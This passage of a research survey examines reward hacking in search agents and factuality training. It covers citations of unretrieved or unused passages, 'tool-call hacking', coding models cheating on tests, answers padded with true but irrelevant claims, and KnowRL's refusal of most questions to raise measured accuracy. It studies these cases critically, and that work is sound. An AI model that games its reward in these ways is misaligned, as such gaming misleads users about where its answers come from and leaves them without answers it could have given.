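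They also repeated the swap test on the two models' new answers, scoring them with the base reward. For the model trained with the stronger penalty, swaps succeeded less often by 2.73 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.34 on MuSiQue, with no clear difference on HotpotQA. One plausible reason is that its original citations were better, so there was less to gain from replacing them.

The penalty is unlikely to explain all this, because it hardly ever applied. The detector fired in 18 of 58,368 training trajectories, about one in 3,200. Those 18 fell into seven groups, each containing answers to a single question, and in two of the groups the training algorithm cancelled the penalty completely. That left only five groups in the whole run that could have pushed the model away from citing unretrieved passages.

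Five altered groups could change the rest of a training run, but that wouldn't mean the penalty made the run better. The researchers trained only one model per reward, and their intervals reflect the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. That variation can be large. For the coding models in SimHack, Deng and colleagues used five real runs of a training set-up to estimate when hacking typically took over in further runs of the same set-up, and the estimate was off by about 24% on average. This doesn't directly measure variation in citation precision, but it makes a 2-point gain between two single runs weak evidence that the penalty caused it.

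### How GRPO cancels a penalty

The penalty cancelled out in the two groups because GRPO compares each answer with the group average. Suppose four answers to a question score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so their relative scores are +1, 0, 0 and −1. If all four cite unretrieved passages, each loses 1.2 points, leaving 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −1.2. The average falls to −0.2, and the relative scores are again +1, 0, 0 and −1. The standard deviation is also unchanged, so training proceeds as if there had been no penalty.

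If only the top answer cites an unretrieved passage, the scores become 0.8, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.7. The offending answer now ranks below the two ordinary ones, but it is still 0.1 above average, so training still makes it slightly more likely. HERALD gives a formula for how much a penalty of size *λ* changes the relative scores before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction *q* of the group incurs the penalty, the average squared change is

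$$\lambda^2 q(1-q)$$

This is zero when *q* is 0 or 1, and largest when half the group is penalized. Raising *λ* has no effect when every answer in the group has the same fault.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide the size of a penalty. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of two answers. Whether their scores are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, GRPO turns them into about −0.71 and +0.71. The paper's proposed alternative scales each part of the reward separately before adding the parts, which preserves more of these differences. It still couldn't recover a penalty that every answer incurred, because there would be no difference to scale.

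Penalties can work well when bad answers are common and the groups are mixed. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a coding model that cheated in 24.2% of its training answers. One test gave 3.5 points to answers that passed, including cheats, and 0.5 to ordinary failures. A second test could identify the cheats, but it required more resources, and the researchers had enough to run it on only about a third of the passing answers.

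Suppose a group contains four cheats and twelve failures. Rescoring the cheats as failures gives all sixteen answers 0.5 points, which only removes the incentive to cheat. Scoring the cheats at −2.5 creates an equally strong incentive against cheating. Cheating fell to near zero within about ten training steps in all three runs that used this penalty and reserved the resource-intensive test for groups with the fewest passing answers. With the same penalty but groups chosen for testing at random, 36–52% of answers were still cheats late in training.

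### Why the loophole went unused

The most important result on learned habits is that the model trained on the base reward never cited a real passage it had not retrieved. This held across 768 answers produced by always taking the likeliest next word and 3,072 produced with some randomness. The model trained with the stronger penalty cited such passages once in the first set and six times in the second. Seven cases are too few to suggest that the penalty made things worse, but there was clearly no existing habit for it to remove.

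The zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, because a rate as high as 0.39% would still produce no cases in 768 independent answers about 5% of the time. Even so, HERALD established that the reward sometimes favored bad provenance (grade two) and found no sign that training had taught the model to exploit this (grade three).

A likely explanation is that the model almost never found the loophole by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this in a small model trained on maths using an AI judge's verdicts. Some of the judges in the study accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, the small model produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 attempts. In three training runs against the most vulnerable judge, it never learned to use them.

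The researchers then put worthless answers into the model's fine-tuning data at different rates, so that the model would produce some kinds more often than others. They define a loophole's *exposure* as the number of answers per training step, multiplied by how often the model produces the bad answer and how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation appeared, the loophole with the highest exposure took hold first. The loophole the judge accepted most often came first in only six. No loophole with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in those runs.

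HERALD's loophole would fall far below that level. With 256 answers per step, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a rate of 18 in 58,368 comes to about 0.08 unretrieved citations per step. Even if the reward had favored every one of them, the exposure would be about 24 times lower than 1.92. The two experiments differ too much to treat 1.92 as a threshold for search agents, but a gap that wide makes the negative result unsurprising.

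Testing a reward can easily give the opposite impression. In Ray's experiments, a search tried ready-made answers against a deliberately faulty maths checker, and in 94 of 100 trials it needed at most two attempts to find one that the checker wrongly accepted. The list of answers already contained the exploits, so the search only had to pick one. HERALD's swap test likewise supplies the bad citation, whereas the model has to produce it during training.

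That was probably difficult in HERALD because the collection of passages was closed. The researchers could look through the whole collection for a substitute, but an agent normally has only what its searches return, so it would have to guess or remember an identifier to cite anything else. On the open web, a model can remember the address of a well-known page.

Deployed chatbots sometimes cite pages their searches didn't return. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users. By its count, about 5.3% of the web addresses ChatGPT cited were missing from its search results, compared with 4.6% for Claude, 0.4% for Grok and zero for DeepSeek. The researchers attribute these citations to the models' memory and found that the cited sites tended to be especially popular. The citations may well support the claims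 beside them, and the study doesn't link them to a training reward. But if a developer trained such a system with HERALD's base reward, it could start with far more unretrieved citations for training to reinforce.

Fine-tuning data could also raise the starting rate. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues put worthless answers into only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and the model went on to exploit the judge in every run. A search agent that first learns from transcripts with citations supplied from memory might therefore behave differently from HERALD's agent. Coding runs by Deng and colleagues also showed that a low starting rate doesn't rule out later exploitation.

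### Retrieved passages that don't support the answer

A developer can sometimes enforce provenance without a penalty. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model to identify the paper that a passage should cite. The agent has five actions to search and read, and its final choice must be a paper it has already retrieved, so the reward only has to depend on that choice. This restriction is easier to impose when the task is to choose one paper than when an agent writes a long report and cites sources in its own words.

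HERALD's swap test covers only citations that are identifiers from a fixed collection, not freely written references or web pages that change. Its zero success rate applies only to the swaps the researchers tried.

The repair also doesn't test whether the cited passages support the claim. An agent could cite everything it retrieved, and HERALD's provenance detector would accept every document without penalty. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and uses a score that penalizes irrelevant citations. Separately, an AI judge scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. A training method called Proof-of-Use tries to address the problem of agents citing documents they didn't use.

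## Search agents that cite evidence they do not use

An agent can cite a passage it retrieved but take its answer from memory. HERALD's provenance penalty does not apply in this case, and a support check will accept the citation if the passage agrees with the answer. Researchers usually have to detect the problem by changing the evidence and seeing what happens to the answer or the citation.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines reliance as a difference between two probabilities. For a claim *c* and a cited document *d*, the score is

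$$\text{CAS}(d,c) = \Pr(c \mid d \text{ present}) - \Pr(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

If a model makes the claim 95% of the time with the document and 94% of the time without it, the score is 0.01 and the document hardly mattered. But if two retrieved documents report the same fact, removing one leaves the other, so both can score near zero even when the model took the fact from them. A high score doesn't show that the document supports the claim either, because a document the model misread can change its answer.

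### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

The best-known figure on reliance comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper that introduced post-rationalization. Retrieval-augmented generation means answering from documents that a search has supplied. The paper calls a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the claim and causally affected it.

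They suggest two tests. The first alters the relevant facts in the cited document, which should make the model change its answer or draw on something else. The second adds irrelevant material, which should leave the citations unchanged. They ran only the second because they thought the first would require a better understanding of the model's internal workings.

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each, and it wrote answers with citations. They then copied a short cited phrase from the answer onto the end of another document and ran the question again. In one example, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union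 address, the model cited that passage as well as two others.

| Where the researchers put the phrase | Cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer | Cases where the model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Document from an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant document the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

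Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is the highest of the three rates, for one model on one set of questions, after the researchers dropped the 30–37% of cases in which the phrase didn't reappear. It is also a share of altered documents that attracted a citation, not of the citations Command R+ ordinarily produces. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have relied on the other two passages. *The Deterministic Horizon* nevertheless repeats the 57% as a figure for current systems in general.

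Khan and Bhuyan ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted phrase. In their main version, they planted the phrase in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim. The control rate in this version is zero by design, because without the phrase the input is the same as before and the model repeats its original answer. With the phrase, the model cited the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, the collection Wallat and colleagues used, and for 2.9% to 14.8% of claims across four collections.

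The control mattered more in another version, where the researchers put the phrase into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Counting any citation of that passage, the rate was 79–90% with the phrase and 100% without it, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited. The rate with the phrase would look terrible without that comparison.

Part of the gap between 14% and 57% may come from the format. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original, whereas Command R+ could add it to a list of citations. In one case, their model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still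 available.

The altered passage does contain words from the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages may be following instructions when it cites this one. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but haven't checked by hand how often it applies. This explanation is hard to apply to the cartoon, which still doesn't mention the film. Either way, the test shows that a few matching words can be enough for a model to cite a passage, but not how often the original answers came from memory.

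### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the source of this behavior inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They ran each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

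One example pairs the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" with the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" The question is the same in both runs, yet copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss think these values mark the name as one that the document also contains. The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", weren't among the most decisive, though they should have been crucial if citing depended on how the model had found the answer.

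The researchers conclude that a citation can come from a name-matching process that runs in parallel with answering. Consistent with this, boosting the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on answer accuracy.

Another of van Dort and Heuss's results fits less well with a separation between citing and answering. On HotpotQA, where questions need several documents, boosting the same components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which would be odd if those components had nothing to do with answering. The study didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so the separation is an inference, and the two processes may overlap. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises a similar problem with experiments that steer a model between a document and its memory. Being able to steer the model doesn't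 establish that it normally makes the choice through the same mechanism.

### Tool-call hacking

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PoU* that training makes search agents less reliant on what they find. They call it *tool-call hacking* when an agent makes plausible search calls to earn its reward but the results have no effect on its reasoning. They attribute this to rewards that cover only the format of the output and the final answer.

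Such a reward gives the same score to an agent that uses its search results and one that ignores them, if both reach the same answer in the right format. It therefore neither penalizes nor directly rewards leaving evidence unused. Training could still teach an agent to ignore its search results if remembered answers were more often correct than answers from the results, or if misreading the results led to mistakes.

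Ma and colleagues' main evidence is about which tools an agent calls. DeepResearcher, an existing agent trained with format and answer rewards, could search the web or open a page in a browser. They retrained it with a third tool, a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), and the diversity of its tool use fell during training. The first version of their paper gives the shares of calls on 1,000 questions, in percent:

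| Agent | Web search | Knowledge graph | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 88.4 | not available | 11.6 |
| DeepResearcher, retrained with three tools | 94.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Agent trained with Proof-of-Use | 51.8 | 27.5 | 20.7 |

This narrowing shows that the agent prefers one tool, but not that it ignores what the tool returns. An agent could send every query to web search and base every step on the results, or divide its calls evenly among three tools and ignore all the results. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that tools that earn reward early get called more often, which could happen even if the agent reads everything they return.

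The drop in browser use is a little more suggestive, because the agent needs the browser to read more than a title and a snippet. But a snippet is still evidence, and it may contain the answer to a short factual question.

In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher began its next step by stating that it had found the information. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use, their method, marked the result as unhelpful and moved to another tool. An agent that continues as usual after its evidence is removed can't be relying on that evidence, at least in that step. Ma and colleagues write that the contrast holds across questions, but they give only one step from each agent and no counts. They also don't show how the model behaved before reinforcement learning, so the example can't establish that the training caused this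 behavior.

Khan and Bhuyan did make that kind of comparison for citations, using the three search agents mentioned in the first section. Only one agent did worse than the model it came from. It followed planted phrases 3.0 percentage points more often on one collection (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8), with no clear difference on the other three. The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 points in either direction, but it could have missed smaller ones.

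The agents also couldn't search during this test, since Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages. That makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the setting where tool-call hacking would occur. For now, there is only limited evidence that answer-only rewards teach agents to ignore their searches.

### What Proof-of-Use rewards

Proof-of-Use changes the output format and the reward. At each step after the first, the agent must say whether the last search was helpful, yes or no, and list the identifiers of the documents it used. Three rewards then apply.

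The *citation reward* is +1 if the tags are well formed, the identifiers appear in the results of that search, and the citations agree with the verdict, which means at least one identifier for "yes" and none for "no". Otherwise it is −1. The reward checks that the cited documents exist and came from that search, but ignores what they contain. An agent earns +1 by answering "yes" and citing any document the search returned, or by answering "no" every time and citing nothing.

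The *perturbation reward* concerns the verdict. If the agent said "yes", the training program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic and measures the probability of "yes" again. With *q* for the original probability and *q′* for the new one, the reward is

$$R_{\text{perturb}} = q - q'$$

A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 therefore earns a reward of 0.7. If the agent said "no", the program replaces one of the returned documents with a snippet that a language model wrote to sound relevant, whether or not it is true. The program then rewards a rise in the probability of "yes".

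This test comes closest to measuring reliance, but it only checks whether the *verdict* depends on the evidence. An agent could learn to give the right verdict by recognizing whether a document is on topic, and still answer from memory. Unrelated text is also the easiest substitute to spot, as Verma's tests on legal citations showed. In the main experiments, the program ran this test on at most one step per attempt.

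The third reward includes a support check, in which GPT-4o-mini scores whether the answer can reasonably follow from all the cited evidence, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The program averages this score with a measure of how well the answer's words match the correct answer.

In the first version of the paper, the total reward is the average of the citation reward, the perturbation reward and this combined answer score. Suppose an agent already knows the answer, runs a search and cites a passage that confirms it. It can earn 1 for the citation, 0.7 for the perturbation and 1 for the answer, an average of 0.9. An agent that learned the answer from the same passage can earn the same reward. To distinguish the two agents, the program would have to change the relevant fact in the passage and check whether the *answer* changed.

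### Better answers, but from which reward?

The agent trained with Proof-of-Use gave better answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the two collections used in training, an AI judge gave it 78.0, compared with 67.4 for the retrained baseline. The paper's first version used the original DeepResearcher as the baseline and reported 76.8 against 66.6. On HotpotQA, the other training collection, the gain was only 1.1 points (65.4 against 64.3), which could easily be chance with 512 questions.

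These scores measure whether the answers are correct, so an agent could improve on them without relying more on its evidence. The rewards may not account for all of the improvement either. Before reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on worked examples from GPT-5 in the new format, while in the first version the three-tool baseline used the original DeepResearcher's data and settings.

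The ablations, in which Ma and colleagues changed or removed one reward at a time, help only a little in judging whether Proof-of-Use increased reliance on cited evidence. They can't settle the question because they don't measure how often an answer depended on the evidence cited for it. Without the AI judge's support score, training became unstable and later collapsed. Running the perturbation test on two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that the perturbation reward works. A run without that reward is a more informative comparison, but they plot its curve without discussing the result.

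### Requiring a chain of evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related shortcut, in which an agent gets the right answer from one or two clues and ignores the rest of the question. Its reward uses a rubric, a list of criteria for grading each attempt. Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts, with placeholders for the people, places or things the agent must identify.

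Take an invented question: in which town was the architect of the library where a certain poet worked born? The rubric would contain three facts:

1. The poet worked at the library.
2. The architect designed the library.
3. The architect was born in the town.

An AI judge first checks that the agent's final response names everything in a fact, then that the pages cited in the response fully support the fact. The judge receives only content that the agent encountered during its search, so a page cited from memory provides no support. The program uses at most 20 cited addresses to stop agents from citing pages in bulk.

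Finally, the program tests whether each supported fact connects to the answer. It starts from the answer and moves between facts that share a name. Suppose the agent has support for facts 1 and 3 but not for fact 2. The program can get from the town to fact 3 and the architect, but it can't reach the library without fact 2. Fact 1 therefore doesn't count, and the agent scores 1/3 instead of 2/3. Without this test, an agent could earn points for a real library and a real poet unrelated to its answer.

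A correct answer gets a reward of 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for its rubric score relative to the best in the group. A wrong answer gets 0, however good the evidence. If another attempt has all three facts, the agent in the example gets 0.8, whereas it would get 0.9 without the connection test.

Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with one for correct answers alone. The table shows their larger model's percentage accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. The limit is the number of tokens the model could work with.

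| Training | 64,000-token limit | 128,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| Reward for correct answers alone | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Reward for correct answers and the rubric | 17.9 | 24.8 |

Training used the shorter limit. With the longer one, the model rewarded for answers alone did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning, while the model with the rubric reward improved. Answer-only training may have taught the model to stop at a shortcut instead of using the extra room to check its work. But the comparison adds the whole rubric at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the connection test.

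An agent can also earn full marks without relying on any of the pages it cites. It could guess the town first, then look for a page to confirm each link. The reward does require a complete set of supporting pages, which may be enough for many readers.

### Does reliance matter if the source supports the claim?

Arguably, it doesn't matter whether an assistant used the evidence it cites. If the cited paper found that moderate evening exercise doesn't delay sleep, it supports that claim however the assistant arrived at it. People often look up a reference for something they already know. An assistant that remembers the right finding and then looks for a paper to cite is also more useful than one that relies on a study of morning exercise and misreads it.

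Wallat and colleagues argue that when a statement comes from a model's memory, the model should leave it uncited or give "model memory" as the source. They point out that many readers can't judge a medical or legal claim for themselves, so they judge it by the credibility of its source. That trust is misplaced if the claim came from the model's memory instead of the cited source.

A stronger reason to care about reliance is that an agent can choose its evidence to fit its answer. Suppose a search returns five studies, and the first four find that evening exercise delays sleep but the fifth does not. An agent that has already settled on "no delay" can cite only the fifth study, and the citation will pass an existence check, a provenance check and a support check. If its answer had depended on all five, it would probably have reported the disagreement.

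An agent's reliance on the evidence it cites also matters when a source might change. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes a compliance assistant whose decision cites paragraph 7 of a document. If removing the paragraph would not change the decision, amending it might not either, and the assistant could keep giving the old answer while citing the new text.

A citation that supports the claim is probably enough for a settled fact that the reader will look up, but not when the evidence conflicts or goes out of date. A support checker can still help in those cases if developers also run it on altered sources. For example, they could edit the exercise paper to report the opposite result and ask the question again. An assistant with good reason to trust its memory might keep its answer, but it should stop citing the paper. If it keeps both, the support check should fail, showing developers that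 the original citation didn't indicate how the assistant would respond to different evidence.

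## Factuality rewards and true but irrelevant claims

A checker that judges support correctly can still accept an answer full of filler. This is a problem for a popular way of making models more accurate, in which a program splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each, and counts the supported ones. Developers then use the result as a reward. A model trained on this reward can improve its score by dropping false claims, but also by adding true claims that are irrelevant.

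### Counting supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern with biographies written by language models:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. For each fact, a program retrieves five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page.
3. A language model reads the passages and judges the fact true or false.

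The score is the share of facts judged true. It measures only precision, so a model can score well by writing very little.

SAFE, a 2024 metric by Wei and colleagues, covers other topics by searching Google. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE extracts claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and then removes any that are irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues' own metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. It uses each claim as a search query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results.

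SAFE and VeriScore also give credit for detail. If *S* of an answer's *T* claims have support, precision is *P* = *S*/*T* and recall is *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), where *K* is the number of supported claims needed for full marks. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims in answers to similar questions. The score for an answer is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The three metrics treat a true but irrelevant claim differently:

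| Metric | Where it looks for evidence | Treatment of a true but irrelevant claim |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | the subject's Wikipedia page | counts if that page supports it |
| SAFE | Google results | removed before the search |
| VeriScore | Google results | counts as supported |

In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, which counted against the score. They marked 8% to 15% of facts from three systems this way. The automatic version can only mark facts as true or false, although limiting the evidence to one Wikipedia page probably excludes a good deal of filler.

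In 2023, irrelevant facts hardly mattered for models answering from memory. Many of them followed from an earlier mistake, such as explaining that a series is a TV show after wrongly listing it among a singer's credits. About 1% of ChatGPT's biographies contained sentences that were off topic in their own right, compared with about 25% of those from Perplexity, a search-based system that often copied irrelevant results.

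Song and colleagues deliberately left a relevance check out of VeriScore. Wei and colleagues had justified such a check with the example of a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and states that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues had not seen this happen in their experiments, but VeriScore was new, so nobody had yet trained a model to score higher on it.

### Leon Wildes and immigration law

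*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes is. The model answered that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and instead gave many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore would rate this answer as both accurate and detailed.

Their reward adds two terms to the precision score:

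$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

Here *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total. The second term rewards detail. The third is meant to protect relevance, and its *w* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. In the main experiment *λ* is 0 and *μ* is 0.1, so there is no separate reward for detail, and the relevance term adds at most 0.1.

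Suppose an answer makes four claims, three of them supported. The first term of its reward is 3/5 = 0.60. Adding six true claims about something else raises that term to 9/11 = 0.82. Even if the original answer wins the judge's preference and the padded one loses it, the padded answer has the higher total, 0.82 against 0.70.

More generally, adding *k* supported claims raises the first term by

$$\frac{k\,(T+1-F)}{(T+1)(T+1+k)}$$

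This gain is always positive, since *F* can't exceed *T*, but it never reaches 1 − *F*/(*T* + 1), however many claims the model adds. The relevance bonus of 0.1 therefore rules out any net gain from padding only if the first term is already at least 0.9, as with 27 supported claims out of 29. The incentive to pad is greatest when the model has little information about the subject, as with Leon Wildes.

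Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added 1 to the reward's denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalizes very short answers. An answer made up of one correct claim scores 0.5, while an answer made up of fifty correct claims scores 0.98. Padding is one way to avoid the penalty.

### Training with and without the relevance term

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples, then used GRPO with four answers per question. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to score each answer, too slow for this training, so they rewrote it to take less than five seconds.

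The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the percentage of the time that GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
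| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The fourth row shows the main result. Precision rose by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims rose by 23%, while GPT-4o slightly preferred the new answers. After fine-tuning alone, the model had a win rate of 51.0.

In the third row, rewarding detail improved both precision and detail, which usually trade off, but the win rate fell to 36.9. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. General statements are easier to get right than specific ones, so adding them raises both precision and detail.

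This is grade-three evidence that training on a score without a relevance check makes answers worse in a way consistent with padding. However, the win rate doesn't count filler claims. It also reflects completeness and style, and it depends on the AI judge's biases. The researchers considered checking the answers by hand too expensive, so no one did.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) saw a similar drop with different models. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, they used VeriScore as the reward for Qwen3-8B. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to compare answers to everyday requests, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. The smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell less, from 41.7 to 38.4. The researchers say a model can exploit VeriScore by adding correct but irrelevant information or by making statements so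 general that they are trivially true. Their published example is of the second kind, so some of the drop may have little to do with relevance.

The reported gains in precision are also less certain than they look. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues evaluated their models with the original VeriScore program, which uses different language models from their faster version, but neither version checks relevance. If training added filler, some of the 23.1-point gain would come from it.

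### Reproducing five factuality methods

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, set out to reproduce this method and four others. They call Meta's version FactGRPO. They first tried to repeat each method's own experiment:

| Method | How it trains | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | prefers answers with a larger share of supported claims | answers became more factual, but a judge liked them less than the published results suggested |
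| FactAlign | labels answers and sentences as good or bad, using SAFE | the released model beat its starting model, but a retrained one did not |
| KnowRL | rewards correct answers to short questions, and also refusals | accuracy rose because the released model refused 93% of questions |
| FactGRPO | uses the reward described above | precision rose by 1 to 3 points, and the number of supported claims fell |
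| FAITH | rewards short answers according to what the model seems to know | small gains on two of four datasets |

The retrained FactAlign model lacked some of the original training data, which may explain its result. The researchers then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave the resulting models the same questions. Only two methods clearly improved on the untrained model. FactGRPO gained 0.017 in *F*<sub>1</sub>@*K* on biographies after a filter removed irrelevant claims, and FAITH achieved high precision by answering in about one word.

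A language model labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question, and irrelevant claims counted as filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one filler claim, and the average reward rose with the number of filler claims.

Some answers from FactGRPO's first run closely resemble the one about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model admitted that it might have no information about him, explained what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it switched to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. If the model had only admitted that it didn't know, the answer would have contained no claims, so the first term would have been 0 and the total reward at most 0.1, from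 the relevance bonus.

These comparisons leave little doubt about grade two. A lecture on garden design receives a much higher reward than an admission of ignorance about Diego Suarez.

### The untrained model's filler

Amatya and colleagues go further and conclude that the model exploits the reward. That is a grade-three claim, and their own figures for the untrained model don't support it. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all the supported ones gives the average amount of filler per answer. The table does this for biographies and for Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual questions from AlpacaEval:

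| Model | Filler per biography | Filler per Alpaca-Fact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.4 of 12.0 supported claims | 4.0 of 19.9 |
| FLAME | 0.9 of 10.6 | 3.7 of 18.2 |
| FactAlign | 1.3 of 11.7 | 3.7 of 18.1 |
| KnowRL | 1.3 of 11.3 | 3.9 of 20.8 |
| FactGRPO | 1.1 of 10.1 | 4.4 of 17.6 |

The untrained model wrote more filler per biography than FactGRPO did. Among the methods that gave long answers, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies (36% to 46%) contained filler, and FactGRPO's 36% was at the bottom of that range.

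Filtering out irrelevant claims cut measured precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. The untrained model's precision fell by 6.8 and 12.7 points, so VeriScore overstates the precision of answers even when the model hasn't been trained to score well on it.

There is weak evidence of an effect on Alpaca-Fact, where filler makes up about 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims and 20% of the untrained model's. But the difference in filler is less than half a claim per answer, and the researchers trained only one model with the complete reward. The change could also come from the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

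However, the reproduction was too small to show that the published method is safe. It ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. It also trained only a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model, while the original training changed all the weights. The average reward rose from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, a gain much smaller than the variation between batches. Since the model barely learned to raise its reward, it can't have learned much about exploiting it.

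The relevance term made little difference at this scale either. The researchers left it out of their first run, and a rerun with the full reward gave nearly the same results. The judge preferred the rerun's answers to the original model's in about a third of cases, so the term added only about 0.03 to the average reward.

The drop in win rates in the two larger studies is therefore still the best evidence that training increases filler. A much more direct test would be to count filler in Meta's models trained with and without the relevance term.

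### Short, safe answers

A model can also raise its precision by writing less. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding it for answers that a second model rated as truthful but not for covering the subject. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On a separate set of difficult questions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 15.3% of the time.

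The researchers also used FActScore as a reward for a version of the model already trained to reason step by step. Its win rate on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, was 29.6%. They attribute this to overly cautious answers, but recall hardly changed, so something else may explain the low win rate. When they added a reward for the number of claims, the win rate rose to 70.3%.

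In the Meta experiments, a reward for detail had the opposite effect, possibly because Li and colleagues' model started with much less detailed answers. It may still have had many relevant facts to add, while the Meta model was already running out of them.

Amatya and colleagues found more extreme examples. FAITH's fine-tuning used short answers to quiz questions, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. It stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning, so the reward probably didn't cause the change.

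KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the average reward for answering is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1. Refusing is better whenever *p* is below 2/3, which is the case for nearly every question in SimpleQA, a deliberately difficult quiz. The published SimpleQA accuracy excludes refusals. In the reproduction, the released model improved from 2.00% to 5.71% by that measure, while the number of correct answers out of 500 fell from nine to two.

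Even this strong incentive didn't always change the model's behavior. In a retraining run with the original paper's settings, the model refused only about 0.2% of the time. It learned to refuse nearly everything when the researchers used the higher learning rate in the released code or skipped the initial fine-tuning.

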